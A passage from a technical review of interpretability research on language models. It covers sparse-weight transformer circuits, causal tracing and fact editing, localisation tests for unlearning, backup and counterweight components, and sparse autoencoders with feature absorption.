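Some researchers test whether a node matters by replacing its activation with the one from a paired prompt, which can hide part of a circuit. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations leaves the name unchanged. The nodes that copy the name then look irrelevant, although the model needs them to find the variable's type.

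Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block, which can make a circuit look more capable than it is. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has length 20. After rescaling to length 1, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. If only two of the nodes remain and the stream's length falls to 4, the signal is still 2/4 = 0.5. To prevent this, Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, and circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

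Finally, a stricter target makes circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. Zhang therefore compares circuits from different models only after trimming each to the same level of agreement with its own model.

### Transformers with few connections

In a dense network, every neuron can read from every channel of the residual stream, so training does little to confine a behaviour to a few components. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code with far fewer connections. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Each network started dense, and they reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also kept only about a quarter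 of the activations at each node location.

The sparse models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a list with one bracket or two, and another was to continue a loop correctly depending on whether it began with "for" or "while". Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with about the same pretraining loss. The circuits were also necessary, since ablating only their nodes severely damaged performance.

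Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If 20 channels feed 20 neurons, a dense model has 400 edges between them. A model with one nonzero weight in 100 has only about four, if the nonzero weights are placed at random. Drori's replication counts nodes instead, and its sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, although the models also had different numbers of nonzero weights. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks.

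Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total model size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. They could both shrink the circuits and improve the predictions by making the model wider without adding nonzero weights, so that the same number of connections could spread over more neurons and channels.

### How does a model close a quotation mark?

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, taking about a day on each. The circuit that closes a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

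First, two neurons in an early MLP respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string begins. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the quote type.

An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the text. It multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key). A larger product gives the earlier token more weight, and the head outputs the weighted sum of a third number from each token (the value). Here, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the neuron that marks the quote, and the value comes from the neuron that records its type.

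For example, if the product is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens, the quote gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the weight. The head's output is then positive after a double quote and negative after a single one, which is enough to choose the matching quotation mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 connect these components to other parts of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

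### The bracket counter and the failure it predicted

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with ] or ]]. In simplified form, it has seven nodes and four edges:

1. An opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head gives all tokens about the same weight, so it outputs the average of the detector over the text so far. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold and predicts ]] if it is high enough.

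A circuit that averages should have trouble with long lists. Suppose a text of ten tokens has one open bracket for a flat list or two for a nested one. The averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If a nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the circuit should mistake it for a flat list. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the circuit mistake the list for a nested one.

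Gao and colleagues caused both errors. The unablated model failed on long nested lists, and the errors tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. This is much stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted behaviour on inputs not used to find it.

The circuit is messier than the three-step description. Gao and colleagues removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested that these components really were redundant. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

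### Does pruning find the method the model really uses?

A search over thousands of nodes may find a set that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. There are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and some choices may work only because the effects of the ablated nodes happen to cancel.

Finding a small circuit for a behaviour doesn't prove that the model had the behaviour to begin with. Drori tested this with a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about Leo with "is". No sensible model of English does this, but about 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of the answers right. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about ten, so the size of a circuit does carry some information.

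Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. Another node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

The clearest case is a task in which the model predicts the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the first name. But the two people had opposite genders in all the examples Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model wasn't using this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the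 target loss. Many of them used the shortcut and failed on same-gender sentences.

Drori used zero ablation for these tests and thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, so the results don't refute the quote and bracket circuits, but they make the checks on the complete model more important. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on one lucky combination.

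*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Yan, Huang and colleagues trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small to compare with their own method. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuits they found in it barely reduced the task score, or even raised it. They selected nodes by estimated effect, which worked poorly for Gao and colleagues, so their selection method may partly explain the result.

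### Can we explain single weights?

Most nonzero weights in a sparse model don't belong to any circuit that anyone has studied. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore examined weights one at a time without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

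They then tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere, which changes the loss by Δ. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo at least 75% of Δ, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should undo at most 25%. No rule may apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would pass without explaining anything.

| Model | Weights with a rule that works on the original text | Weights with a rule that works reliably on new text |
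|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover samples of nonzero MLP weights. In the dense models, most of the apparent explanations were accidents of the original text and did not hold on new text. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training data. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that affect the loss most had a reliable rule. Hardly any weights in the dense models had so large an effect, as we would expect if dense models spread each job over many weights.

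One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that depends on meaning or distant text, which these short rules can't easily express. The percentages also changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

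### The same number of weights in more neurons

If features interfere because they share neurons, spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should reduce the interference. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a small network, split each neuron into two, and divided its input weights between the two halves. Both halves also needed output weights, which raised the total, so the researchers removed the smallest weights to return to the original number and then continued training.

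The simplest task has 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four. The answer is "true" if every input in at least one group is true. A dense network with eight neurons got 78.7% right. A network with 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights got 88.7% right when the inputs were split at random, and 99.4% when each group was kept together.

A random split helps because it breaks up a larger share of the collisions between groups than of the groups themselves. Suppose a coin toss sends each input of a neuron to one half or the other. Two groups of four inputs still share a neuron completely only if all eight inputs end up in the same half, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. A single group stays whole with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. The split therefore breaks up most groups too, which helps explain why keeping each group's inputs together works better.

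Splitting neurons also improved accuracy on several image datasets, where random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features. The gains were largest in narrow networks and shrank as the original network got wider, which fits with interference being the cause. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the gain. Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers, but Gao and colleagues saw a similar benefit from extra width in theirs, along with smaller circuits.

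### Can we learn about dense models from sparse ones?

Weight-sparse models are unlikely to replace today's language models. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and the training method still computes updates for all the zeros. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons in each MLP instead of the number of weights, and it also reports compact, readable circuits.

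To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* to a dense one. Each attention or MLP block has a bridge that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the predictions of the dense model alone when one model computes the first layers and the other computes the rest.

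A bridge can translate a change in one understandable channel of the sparse model into a change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues took the sparse channel that records the quote type and calculated how it would differ if the string had begun with a single quote. They then used the bridge to translate that difference and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, changing a channel that is active on lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

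This evidence comes from two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model. It shows that the translated directions influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same small circuit.

Yan and colleagues avoid training a second model from scratch by approximating a weight matrix W of an existing model as a product AB of two mostly zero matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and fine-tuned the remaining nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for their weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1% as much training text. Ablating its circuits reduced performance on all four tasks. But the loss before fine-tuning was 3.90, so the final circuits belong to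 a model that needed further training after the replacement.

There is some direct evidence that sparse and dense models have things in common. Both predict many of the same tokens poorly, and Gao and colleagues' long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A dense model could make the same mistake for another reason, but the sparse circuit at least led to a correct prediction about dense models.

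In Zhang's experiments, removing weights from a network did not reduce the number of nodes in its circuits. He removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes then had about a third as many weights at 70% and a ninth as many at 90%. In the original model, a circuit contained 15% of all nodes on average, and in the four models pruned by his main method, this average was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. The small circuits of Gao and colleagues therefore probably depend on training with few connections, which allows the network to develop a different organisation. The relationship between the number of weights and circuit size may also differ between images and language.

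Zhang also measured how much the circuits of different classes overlap. In the original classifier, about 2,000 nodes, roughly a sixth of a typical circuit, belonged to at least 90% of the circuits he extracted. That is around 14 times as many as we would expect by chance, and pruning didn't reduce the overlap.

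## Can a behaviour be located in particular neurons or layers?

Researchers can often trace a behaviour to a range of layers, and sometimes to one or two neurons with a large effect on it. But a component may have a large effect only because it passes information on, and editing it may work no better than editing another part of the model. Most of the evidence concerns facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, because questions about facts have short answers that are easy to score.

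### How does causal tracing work?

*Causal tracing* measures which activations are enough to bring back an answer that the model has lost. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
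2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute their output from this mixture.

The total effect of the noise is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. The *indirect effect* of the restored activation is the restored probability minus the corrupted one. In one trace of the Space Needle fact, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total effect.

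Meng and colleagues repeated this for every token and layer of GPT-2 XL and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring activations just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from them. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

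They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. But a single MLP adds so little that restoring it alone makes little difference. Researchers therefore usually restore several neighbouring layers together, sometimes ten at a time, which makes a trace less precise than it may look.

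### How does neuron attribution work?

Restoring every neuron in GPT-2 XL one by one, at every token, would take a very long time. *Neuron attribution* instead calculates a score for each neuron's share in one output. The simplest version multiplies the neuron's activation aⱼ by the gradient of the output S:

scoreⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ.

The gradient is the rate at which S changes when aⱼ changes slightly. The score therefore estimates how much S would fall if the activation went to zero, assuming the rate stays constant. *Integrated gradients* avoids this assumption by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual activations.

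These methods can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and S is the sum of their activations, capped at 1.

| Method | What it measures | Score of each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | the loss when one neuron goes to 0 and the other stays at 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | the effect of a tiny change, scaled up | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | the average effect as both neurons rise from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
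| Tracing | the gain when one neuron returns after both have gone to 0 | 1 |

All four scores are correct. In the previous section's terms, each neuron is sufficient but not necessary.

Researchers often check an attribution by changing the neurons it identifies. Dai and colleagues, for example, amplified or suppressed a model's expression of a fact by adjusting the activations of what they called "knowledge neurons". Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that this check doesn't show whether changing other parts of the network would work just as well.

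A few neurons have large effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four language models true and false statements and measured how strongly each model preferred the right verdict. Replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their values from a matching statement of the opposite kind lowered this preference by 53% to 57%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron was enough. However, the replacement reverses the neurons' signal instead of removing it. If the effect is proportional to the signal, removing the signal would lower the preference by only about 26% to 28%, so most of the verdict would come from other parts of the model.

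### Carrying a fact and storing it

A component can carry a fact without storing it. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 adds the direction for "Seattle" to the residual stream. The stream carries it forward to the activations after layer 10, so restoring those activations brings back the answer even if layers 6 to 10 did nothing. Restoring only the output of an MLP doesn't fully solve this problem, because the MLP in layer 10 may respond to a signal from layer 5 and rewrite it in another form. The layer 10 MLP is then important for the answer, but the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is in the weights of layer 5.

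Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring an activation while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. So the MLPs in between do something essential with the subject's name. But the experiment changes only activations, so it can't show directly what the weights store.

Copying weights from one model to another is a better test. In *Where Identity Lives* (August 2026), Ko, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, on profiles of individual people. They then copied some of the fine-tuned weights into the original model and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the right answers. The MLP weights alone achieved 79% of the gain from copying both the MLP and attention weights, and the attention weights alone achieved 58%.

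These shares add up to 137%, so the two parts' contributions aren't simply additive. The two kinds of weight may be able to serve some of the same functions, or the score may rise more slowly as the answers become more likely. The experiment supports storage mainly, but not exclusively, in the MLPs.

The transplant result also agrees fairly well with tracing. Ko and colleagues corrupted the prompt by swapping in another person's picture or name. With pictures, the MLPs had their largest effects in layers 7 to 12, and transplanting layers 8 to 15 gave the largest gain. With names, the largest effects were in layers 0 to 5. The location of facts about a person therefore depends partly on how the prompt identifies that person. Fine-tuning makes the search easier, because the two models differ only in what it changed. Facts from pretraining may be more spread out.

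Ko and colleagues used these results for *unlearning*, training a model to lose specific knowledge. They trained only selected MLP layers and added a second objective that preserved the model's descriptions of clothing, hair and other visible things. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about the people to be forgotten fell from 84% to 36%, and correct answers about other people fell from 83% to 75%. An existing method with the same forgetting objective, but without the layer restriction or the second objective, left these at 60% and 74%. This comparison doesn't show how much each change helped, but Ko and colleagues report that restricting the layers reduced the damage to other abilities in further tests.

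### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing. They changed the weights of one middle-layer MLP in GPT-2 XL to insert a new answer, and the edited model gave that answer for 99.8% of the facts in one benchmark. Their method, ROME, seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. (A later section explains how such edits work.)

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact's trace is strong. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and found many peaks outside the layers that people usually edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

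At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and trace strength was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%.

A weakness of these last figures is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation, leaving much more for the trace to explain, yet the trace never explained more than a further 3.2%. It helped most reliably in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject.

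Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The trace may correctly show where the information normally passes, even though an edit would work in many other places.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example that fits this explanation. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after each layer as the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". No token related to South Africa ranked in the top ten until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact, we would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one.

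The same July 2026 paper shows that the traced layer can depend on the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the trace pointed to these layers:

- layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of"
- layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of"
- layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

Two wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18 and 14. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the layer changes with the wording. The sentences also give the model different clues. Still, anyone trying to edit "the layer that stores the fact" would have had three candidates for the Eiffel Tower alone.

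The broader region that Meng and colleagues found has held up better. Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026) traced facts in masked diffusion models. Unlike GPT, these models start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using text on both sides. The MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject, again had a large effect. One of the two main models, Dream, started from the weights of an ordinary language model, so the similarity may be inherited. The other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch, so it is stronger evidence.

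The peaks were weaker and more spread out than in ordinary models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Editing worked best at the same token and in the early to middle layers, though the best layers didn't exactly match those found by tracing. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

New facts may be best learned in yet another part of the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, froze Llama-3.1-8B and added small trainable matrices to its early, middle or late layers. For new facts, matrices in the late layers worked best of the three, and those in the early layers worked poorly. For new words that stand for existing concepts, training matrices in only the early layers worked almost as well as training them in all layers (97.2% against 99.7%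 correct). These results show where added matrices work best for learning, which may not be where the model stores what it already knows.

### What happens when the location is known?

Comparing two attribution methods can't show whether either finds the right neurons. Suppose each method picks 100 neurons for a fact, and they agree on 90. Both may be right, or both may tend to select neurons that are very active for every fact. In an ordinarily trained model, the only way to tell which is to use another localisation method, which also needs checking. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular. It also cites Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that attribution picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts.

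Published in July 2026, LACUNA is a testbed that avoids the problem by fixing the location before the model learns the information:

1. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 made-up people with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own random 5% of the weights. The sets don't overlap, and they are scattered over all layers except the last two.
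3. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while general text could change all of them.
4. They asked unlearning methods to remove the details of people from three groups and keep those of people from the other three.

The 5% is close to the minimum. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the details well enough to be useful.

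To score a method, Boglioni and colleagues measured how much it changed each weight. They then calculated the chance that a random weight from the "forget" groups had changed more than a random weight from elsewhere. This chance, the AUC, is 1 for perfect localisation and 0.5 for guessing. They tried several ways to measure the change and used the best result for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the share of answer tokens that were still correct after unlearning.

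| Method | Where it makes changes | AUC | To be forgotten | To be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | MLPs in layers 4 to 8, based on earlier tracing work | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | modules where the gradients for the two sets differ | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | wherever training against the unwanted answers leads | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | only the weights known to hold the information | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

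In the larger model, the first two methods again scored 0.500, SimNPO scored 0.512 and OracleGrad 0.911.

OracleGrad's high AUC is expected, since it is given the right location in advance. The more interesting result is that, with that location, a very simple training method made the model forget the most here. Boglioni and colleagues also briefly retrained the unlearned models on other people's details, then prompted them for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The OracleGrad model leaked the fewest email addresses, although the SimNPO model was equally resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers.

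SimNPO removed most of the answers, though its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored them. A model can evidently stop giving an answer without much change to those weights, because the answer also depends on other weights that retrieve it and pass it on.

The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence against layer-level localisation than they seem. Since the weights were scattered at random, every eligible layer contains about the same share of them, and a method that only chooses layers can't do better than guessing. AlphaEdit and MemFlex could have scored higher by changing the right weights within the parts they chose, but Boglioni and colleagues checked this and found no improvement. LACUNA therefore tests whether a method can find individual weights, not whether ordinary training puts facts in the middle layers. Boglioni and colleagues also didn't run causal tracing.

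### Three ways to miss the location

Suppose a researcher ablates component A to find out whether a behaviour depends on it. The result can be misleading for at least three reasons, each of which can be checked with a different test.

| Cause | What happens when A goes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared channels: A also serves other behaviours | other behaviours suffer too | measure unrelated behaviours |
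| Redundant copies: B already does the same job | little changes, and B's output stays the same | ablate A and B together |
| Backup: B takes over once A is missing | the damage is smaller than A's contribution, and B's output changes | measure B before and after |

Shared channels are the easiest to detect. Ko and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered for questions about a person's identity and for questions about what the picture shows, such as hair colour. The weights that mattered for each kind of question overlapped least in the language model's MLPs and most in the parts that process the image. Low overlap makes side effects from editing less likely, but the overlap is only estimated from gradients.

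LACUNA shows more clearly that information stored in separate weights can still share channels. The information to be forgotten and the information to be kept are in different weights, but AlphaEdit damaged both. Boglioni and colleagues found that questions with the same format produced strongly overlapping activations, so AlphaEdit couldn't target one set of information without affecting the other.

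It is harder to show that a model stores redundant copies of a fact. Redundant copies would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in so many layers, but the same result would follow if each edit overrode a single original. A trace that changes location when the prompt is reworded doesn't prove that there are several copies either, because different prompts may reach the same copy by different routes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing the suspected copies separately and together, which none of these studies did for the facts they edited.

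Backup components can be detected because their output changes after the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a language model with seven billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution. Without backup, we would expect it to fall by at least that much, because later layers also lose information they use.

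In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. Several later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. They called this partial compensation the *hydra effect*. Redundant copies can't explain it if their outputs stay the same, because the outputs of these later layers changed. The model also didn't learn it from *dropout*, a training method that randomly silences parts of the network, because it was trained without dropout. They described these first examples as largely anecdotal.

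Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that components like these may not take over. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A true backup adds 0 while A works and 1.5 when A is removed. A *counterweight* always adds −0.5 times A's signal, so it adds −1.5 while A works and 0 when A is removed. In both cases, removing A lowers the score by only 1.5 and raises the other component's contribution by 1.5, so the two look the same in an ordinary ablation.

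Weakening A gradually can distinguish a counterweight from a backup. At half of A's usual signal, the counterweight contributes −0.75, while a backup that switches on only when A is nearly gone still contributes 0. Ahmad and colleagues did this with the neurons that strongly affected true-or-false verdicts. They measured how 81 later components responded at full signal, no signal and fully reversed signal, and fitted a straight line for each. The slope was reliable for 68 of them. The lines predicted the responses at half strength fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 68 components, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on in the same direction.

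This is good evidence that many apparent backups in this task were already at work before the ablation. The proportion of counterweights may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also tested seven attention heads that followed the same rule in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 Small, and all seven were counterweights. McGrath and colleagues compared only the intact model with the ablated one, so their results can't show whether layer 20 was a backup or a counterweight.

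## Does recovering the features make behaviour easier to locate and edit?

Recovering a model's features can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, and sometimes allows one of them to be removed cleanly. But if a property already has a name and labelled examples, simpler methods usually detect and change it better. The main recovery method, the sparse autoencoder, also makes systematic errors that can mislead anyone using it to find or edit a behaviour.

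### How does a sparse autoencoder work?

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save its activations h at one layer, and train the SAE on them. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

z = ReLU(Uh + b).

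The decoder multiplies each latent's direction Dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + c.

Training adjusts U, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. If the activations are a weighted sum of features, researchers hope that each Dᵢ will end up as one feature's direction. Unlike in compressed sensing, training must also find the directions.

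SAEs can be much wider than the layer they describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 channels. An average of 80 to 320 latents were active per token, depending on the setting.

The penalty makes the strengths too small. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's strength is z and the penalty's weight is λ, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest latents and need no such penalty, while JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of their strength.

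Latents come without names, so Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. A second model then used the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the latent. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses, which would be about 50% by chance because half of the texts activate it.

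To edit the model, researchers *clamp* a latent, which means changing its strength from zᵢ to a chosen value α. They then decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error, h − ĥ, so that the SAE's own mistakes don't alter the model. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

new h = h + (α − zᵢ)Dᵢ.

Setting α to zero ablates the latent. If "French" has a strength of 3, clamping it to 10 adds 7 times its direction. If the "Quebec" direction has an inner product of 0.2 with the "French" direction, this raises the reading for "Quebec" by 1.4. An SAE can give overlapping features separate names, but editing one can still affect others because their directions overlap.

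### Why does a general latent fall silent?

The feature "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" appears, so the sparsity penalty favours an SAE that represents both with a single latent.

Suppose the two features have directions w_S and w_short, which have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each would have a total strength of 2 on "short". Now move a share δ of the S direction into the "short" latent:

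- The "starts with S" latent keeps the direction w_S, but its encoder reads along w_S − δw_short.
- The "short" latent gets the direction w_short + δw_S, and its encoder still reads along w_short.

| Token | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Reconstruction | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 | 0 | w_S | 1 |
| "short" | 1 − δ | 1 | w_S + w_short | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, but the penalty falls as δ grows. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Many SAEs require all directions to have length 1, so the "short" latent would then need a strength of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than 2.

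Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. The derivation only shows that the loss falls along this particular path, but they also observed absorption in training, even without superposition. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present.

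In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of S words detected. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe detected its first letter.

Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main S latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it at this token sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. Once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

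So ablating the main latent for "starts with S" would leave the model's encoding of "short" unchanged. Ablating the "short" latent would remove the information about the word's first letter, but probably also much of its meaning.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Average rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They tested only first-letter features, and their measure depends on thresholds they set by hand. It also misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature, so they think it probably underestimates absorption.

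A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, so general latents can't depend on specific ones for the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues report that this design lowered first-letter absorption in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less of the activations' variance.

### Are latents the model's own units?

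Researchers choose the number of latents in advance, and this choice affects which features they find. A wider SAE may *split* one latent into several. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words with a capital L and another for words with a lowercase l. This split is easy to understand and may be useful.

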